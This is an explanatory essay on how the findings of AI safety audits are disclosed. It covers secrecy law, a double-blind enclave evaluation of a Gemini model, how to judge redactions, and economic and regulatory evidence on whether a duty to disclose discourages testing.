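Danger alone doesn't make a finding classified in the United States. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information, or if the information was produced by or for the government. It normally couldn't classify a private auditor's own biology results. But an auditor that uses classified information to design its tests may have to let the government review anything it wants to publish.

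Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design regardless of who works it out. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

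O'Brien and colleagues warn that someone who prompts a model and receives nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties under this law or the Espionage Act, though they note that such a case would raise new legal questions. An auditor therefore needs legal advice before testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, not just before publishing the results.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration have found a way to work around the secrecy. The agency's experts tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, without the secrets behind it. To protect its users, Anthropic used the list to build a filter for suspicious conversations, and it described the filter publicly in August 2025.

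### Testing a model with hidden questions

A developer and an auditor may each want to hide something from the other. The auditor usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. The developer could avoid this by giving the auditor the model's weights, but would risk losing its most valuable asset.

In summer 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tried a double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used software from OpenMined, which makes tools for working with private data, and unpublished questions from MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a second test by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own questions.

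MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains the procedure, which worked roughly like this:

1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run and who would receive the results.
2. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware provided a signed record of the code it was running.
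3. Google sent in the encrypted weights, and AVERI sent in the encrypted questions.
4. The model answered inside the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it then graded.

The code can contain trade secrets, so OpenMined's software lets each side hide parts of its own code. The hidden parts can use only approved operations, which can't send data over the network. AVERI could in principle approve Google's code without reading all of it.

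The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in the approved form, so AVERI accepted a setup in which nobody could inspect everything. Google's services also helped verify that the enclave was running the right code, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, unlike the largest frontier models. Encryption added less than 5% in computing overhead, but agreeing on contracts and reviewing code took much more effort.

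Using the enclave also left open what to publish. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither released a safety score. For another test, the auditor and developer could agree beforehand to publish the score, whatever it was. This would be especially useful for a biological test because the auditor could keep both the questions and the harmful answers secret. But a developer that disputed the score would have trouble checking it without seeing those questions and answers.

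Enclaves are also a poor substitute for wider access to a company, because an auditor can't interview staff or investigate an incident by running a fixed set of questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred work on the developer's premises for tests that look inside a model, but thought it wasn't yet feasible. Since then, developers have begun to admit embedded assessors.

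### Danger or embarrassment?

Critics of secrecy can point to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the government refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court sided with the government without reading the report. When the report was declassified decades later, the families found that it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment.

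The families sued again, alleging fraud, and lost. In 2005 an appeals court accepted that the government might originally have meant that details of the aircraft itself were sensitive. Even with the full document available, people could disagree about whether the secrecy had been justified.

AI developers, like government officials, have a motive to call embarrassing facts dangerous. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but a voluntary contract may let a developer redact almost anything non-public. METR checks some redactions and reports on them, but many outside tests have no such check.

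A reader can test a redaction made on safety grounds by asking what an attacker could do with the missing information that they couldn't do without it. If there is a plausible answer, the next question is whether the developer could have removed only the dangerous detail. The reader can also check whether the developer publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering.

The name of a virus in an evaluation question could easily pass this test, and so could a working jailbreak. A total score usually would not, particularly if the developer advertised its previous model's low score on the same evaluation. The number of months a safety filter was switched off would also fail once the developer turned it back on, but the developer could still withhold how the filter works.

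Developers may fairly object that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination. For example, an attacker might learn from the date of a repair which older version to steal. But the developer should be able to describe the risk in general terms. If it says only "safety reasons", readers can't apply the test and shouldn't assume that the redaction was necessary. Commercial secrets are a separate matter, and a developer that is protecting them should say so.

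### The invented case

If the developer in the invented case agreed to the disclosure timetable, the auditor's short public statement could read: "In our tests, this model gave people without expert training serious help towards making a biological weapon. We believe a determined user could get around its safeguards, and the developer disagrees." The statement should leave out the pathogen, the prompts, the model's answers and any method of defeating the safeguards. Those details belong in the earlier private message to CAISI, sent through a secure channel. If the developer is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, it could also use the Forum to tell other companies how to test for the same problem. The second sentence of the statement is the riskier one, because attackers could learn from it that this model may be worth trying. The auditor could drop that sentence if the developer postponed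 the release, but if the release went ahead, customers and officials would have a strong claim to know about the dispute. The biological findings are probably not classified, so the main legal obstacle is still the NDA.

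## Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A developer that must reveal whatever its auditors find may run fewer tests, keep them in-house or give outsiders less access. A rule meant to expose dangers would then leave everyone knowing less about them. Economists have studied this problem in the sale of ordinary products, and regulators of pollution, aviation and medicine have tried to reduce it by protecting people and companies that report. A duty to publish would probably discourage some testing of AI models, but a duty to tell only a regulator should discourage less, especially if the law also requires the test.

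### What economic theory predicts

People have more reason to seek information if they can hide bad results. Shavell (1994) modelled this incentive in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. In his model, sellers who are free to keep quiet investigate too much, and a duty to disclose is better for society. Buyers, unlike sellers, may need to be free to keep quiet. An oil company, for example, would have little reason to survey a farmer's land before buying it if it then had to tell the farmer about the oil. A developer is a seller, so Shavell's result favours a duty to disclose.

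But the result depends on sellers and buyers knowing equally little at the start, as Bar-Gill and Porat explain in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). They imagine a homeowner who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If she would have to disclose a surveyor's report, she may not hire a surveyor, and buyers will assume her house is average. A developer may similarly suspect a problem in its AI model before an audit begins. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, a duty to disclose still works better than voluntary disclosure. That can change if the seller can fix the problem before the sale, and fixing problems is the main reason to test an AI model before release.

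Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give more support to the objection to a duty. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause, and customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or no results. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests can publish good results and hide bad ones, while one that doesn't test loses sales because customers suspect it of hiding something. A duty to disclose removes both incentives to test, so fewer companies do. Society may still gain, because customers hear about every danger that companies find. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

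Their model leaves out repairs, so it understates the benefit of private testing. It also assumes that customers suffer the harm, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have used the AI model that helped the attacker. In their model, the disclosure rule would make no difference if companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, because customers would expect full compensation. But no AI developer could fully compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

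### When silence is bad news

A duty to disclose may be unnecessary if outsiders can work out the truth from a company's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If a box held three apples, he would say so, because buyers would pay more for three than for none. Buyers therefore take silence to mean the box is empty, and "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

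Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The conclusion holds only if communication costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

How much outsiders can infer from a developer's silence depends on whether they know it has tested its model. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are dangerous, that a test always reveals which ones, and that developers publish only reassuring results. If outsiders know that a developer has tested its model and it publishes nothing, they can be certain that the model is dangerous. If they know only that half of all developers test, silence raises the probability of danger from 20% to 33%, because most silent developers never tested.

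METR offered companies a silent exit in its Frontier Risk Report, which blocks the inference in this way. A company missing from the report may have left after a bad result, declined to take part or never been invited. Bar-Gill and Porat mention a similar practice among rating agencies, whose contracts let a company hide both an unwanted rating and the fact that it bought one. METR could restore the inference by naming every company that begins an assessment, without revealing any findings, but some companies might then refuse to begin.

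A duty to disclose can even make silence less suspicious. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". If disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so sellers test and publish to dispel that suspicion. Under a duty that everyone obeys, silence can only mean that the seller didn't test, so buyers have no reason to infer a bad result.

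Outsiders can also ask developers directly. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that voluntary disclosure stops working if a buyer may ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a true answer. Under California's SB 53, a developer may refuse to answer such a question but may not give a misleading answer about catastrophic risk. A large customer or an insurer could ask every developer the same question and learn something from which ones refused.

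### A worked example

In this invented example, a thorough test costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a danger. If it finds one, the developer can repair the model privately, which is worth $15 million because it avoids later accidents and lawsuits. If the finding becomes public, the developer loses $12 million in sales and reputation. If only a regulator hears of it, the developer loses $5 million through delay and extra work.

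| Rule | Value to the developer of finding a danger | Expected gain from testing | Chance of danger above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $15 million | 0.2 × 15 − 1 = $2 million | 7% |
| Report to a regulator only | $10 million | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 million | 10% |
| Public disclosure | $3 million | 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −$0.4 million | 33% |

The developer runs the test if it has no duty to disclose the results, but would rather not know them if it has to publish them. A duty to disclose them confidentially halves its gain from testing compared with having no duty, but the test is still worth running.

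The last column shows which tests the developer would give up. Under the public duty, it would stop testing models it thinks have between a 7% and a 33% chance of being dangerous. It would still test the models it suspects most, because finding a danger is still worth $3 million. But if publicity cost more than the repair is worth, finding a danger would be a net loss, and the developer would be most reluctant to test those models.

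The example also leaves out the benefit of good results. Under the public duty, 80% of tests would produce a clean result that the developer could advertise. If each clean result brought in more than $0.5 million, testing would be profitable again.

### If the law requires the test

If the law requires testing, a developer can't avoid bad news by not testing. In the example, the developer would have to test even though it would lose an average of $0.4 million under the public duty, and the public would get both the repair and the information. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose the results.

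Real governments regulate testing imperfectly. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could likewise meet a vague requirement with a weak test. Suppose a superficial test costs $0.1 million and has only a 2% chance of finding the danger. Under the public duty, choosing this test would cost the developer an average of $0.04 million, a tenth of what the thorough test would, so it would choose the superficial one. If the developer had to tell only a regulator, it would gain $0.1 million from the superficial test and $1 million from the thorough one, so it would choose the thorough one.

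Confidential reporting can therefore help even when testing is compulsory, because a law can't easily specify how hard a tester must look. Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. In the model in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018), stricter enforcement makes companies report less selectively but also search for less information.

Rules for frontier AI differ in how they combine testing and disclosure. The EU's code generally requires both outside evaluation and a report to a regulator, while Illinois's annual audits need not test any models. California's duty to publish summaries covers only assessments under a large developer's own framework, which gives the developer some reason to run the tests most likely to produce awkward results outside that framework.

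### Environmental self-audits

Companies that check their own pollution run into the same problem. The brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. State officials, who would never have known otherwise, used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) showed that ordinary fines make companies investigate too little, because investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn about problems the company decides not to fix.

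Many states responded with an audit privilege, which keeps the documents from a company's environmental self-audit out of court. Oregon passed one of the first in 1993, and by August 2001, 25 states had one. Twenty of those also offered some immunity from penalties. Oregon's privilege doesn't cover information that the law already requires a company to collect or report, or anything that officials observe or measure themselves, such as air quality outside a factory.

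The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed broad privileges and offered lower fines instead. One part of its fines takes away what a company saved by breaking the rules, and the other punishes the company for the gravity of the violation. Under the Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days (originally 10), corrects it within 60 days and meets other conditions. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm.

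Companies disclosed many violations under the EPA's Audit Policy, but most were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 Audit Policy cases, covering about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but 17% of those in the ordinary cases. The average fine before any reduction was $5,674 per violation in the Audit Policy cases and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases.

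The structure of the fines may explain this pattern. Confessing saves a company money, on average, when its chance of getting caught is higher than the share of the fine it would still owe after confessing. The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million and charged $52,264, so GTE gained by confessing unless its chance of getting caught was below about 2%. By contrast, a company that had saved millions by not installing pollution controls would have to pay those millions back even if it confessed.

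This shows that when disclosure is voluntary, even a generous discount may not lead companies to disclose their worst findings. The policy may still have encouraged serious self-auditing. Companies may have found major leaks and repaired them quietly, and nobody knows how many audits they kept to themselves.

In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) studied what happened after nearly 3,500 facilities reported their own violations between 1997 and 2003. They found that regulators scrutinized these facilities less under the Clean Air Act and that the facilities' compliance improved. A later draft found strong evidence of benefits only among facilities that already had clean records, though the abstract of the published study (2011) reports better compliance and environmental performance among disclosers generally. Because companies chose whether to disclose, the better-run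 ones may have been more likely to do so.

In *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, Stafford (2007) noted that the EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy was a voluntary survey of a few participating companies. She also found that hazardous-waste facilities faced fewer inspections after disclosing, which gives companies a reason to confess strategically.

The evidence on whether enforcement leads to more self-reporting is mixed. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or prosecutions. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. Large companies were more likely to use it than small ones.

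Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed larger fines for companies that don't investigate. Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm, and the regulator would discover it half the time if the company had investigated but only a quarter of the time if it hadn't. A fine of $20 million if the company had investigated and $40 million if it hadn't would make the expected fine $10 million either way, so the company would have no reason to stay ignorant. Legislators could similarly set a higher penalty for an AI developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it properly.

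### Aviation and hospitals

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash and told their company, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but soon handed the reports over to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

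NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, and it also waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reported within ten days. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still pursue a violation using evidence from other sources.

Hospitals have a stronger privilege under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Doctors and hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and injured patients usually can't obtain those analyses for a lawsuit. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's original medical records, so a lawyer can still reconstruct what happened. Courts in Kentucky and Florida have refused to let hospitals use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required.

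| Protection | What it protects | What investigators can still use |
|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | The company, from the punitive part of a fine | The disclosed facts; the rest of the fine still applies |
| Oregon's audit privilege | Documents from the self-audit | Required records and the regulator's own measurements |
| Aviation reporting | The reporter's identity, and often the reporter from a penalty | Evidence from other sources, and reports about accidents or crimes |
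| Patient safety privilege | Analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | Medical records and other separate records |

There is little evidence on how much these protections increase reporting. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the aviation programme's effectiveness. The programme receives many reports, but it is hard to tell how many of these pilots would have sent without protection.

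Legal protection doesn't guarantee reporting. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients to their hospitals' own reporting systems. Staff often hadn't recognised the event as something to report, so fear of lawsuits was only part of the problem.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The EPA can't regularly inspect every factory, so it needs companies to look for their own violations. There are far fewer frontier developers. METR lists only five companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. A regulator could ask each developer, before every release, who had tested the model and how. A developer that had skipped testing would be relatively easy to spot, and outsiders could draw clearer conclusions from a developer's silence than they can from a seller's silence in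 a market with thousands of sellers.

But because there are so few developers, each one matters more to an auditor. By their authors' own account, concern about keeping developers' cooperation affected both METR's Frontier Risk Report and the drafting of the Hugging Face report. So fear of losing access already limits what auditors publish, even though no law requires them to disclose anything.

Developers are unlikely to stop testing altogether. They need to know whether their models work, customers ask about safety, and their own frameworks and the EU's code call for evaluations. The closest evidence probably comes from Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews about cybersecurity, in which fear of disclosure affected written reports much more than testing. A duty of public disclosure for AI might similarly have more effect on who does the testing, how deeply they look and what they record than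 on whether any testing happens.

The design of the duty could make this worse. If the law required disclosure only when an outside auditor found the danger, a developer could avoid disclosure by having its own staff run the same test. The duty should therefore cover a dangerous-capability finding no matter who makes it, so that the developer has less to gain by keeping auditors out.

The EPA's policy excludes serious harm and the aviation programme excludes accidents, so neither shows how companies would behave if they had to disclose their most serious findings. A regulator can reduce the fine for a polluter that reports its own violation, but a developer whose model has a dangerous capability may have broken no law, so there may be no fine to reduce. The regulator could instead offer confidentiality and a chance to fix the problem before the public hears about it.

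The argument that a duty to disclose discourages testing is a good reason not to require immediate publication of every finding. It is a much weaker reason to let developers hide dangerous capabilities from regulators, particularly where the law can require the testing as well as the disclosure.

### The invented case

A duty to disclose can't discourage the test in the invented case, because the auditor has already done it, but it could affect whether the developer hires an auditor for its next model. Outsiders can learn nothing from the company's silence, since they don't know that an audit took place, and an NDA like OpenAI's probably stops the auditor from telling them. If the auditor could disclose just that it had tested the model, customers and officials could at least ask for the results. A confidential report to a regulator would harm the company less than publicity, and the company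 might accept such a duty if its rivals had the same one. But the worked example assumes that a developer values the chance to fix problems, and this developer thinks its safeguards are already good enough. It may see the auditor's warning as a burden with no benefit, and even a duty to report confidentially could make it less willing to invite an auditor back unless the law required an audit.
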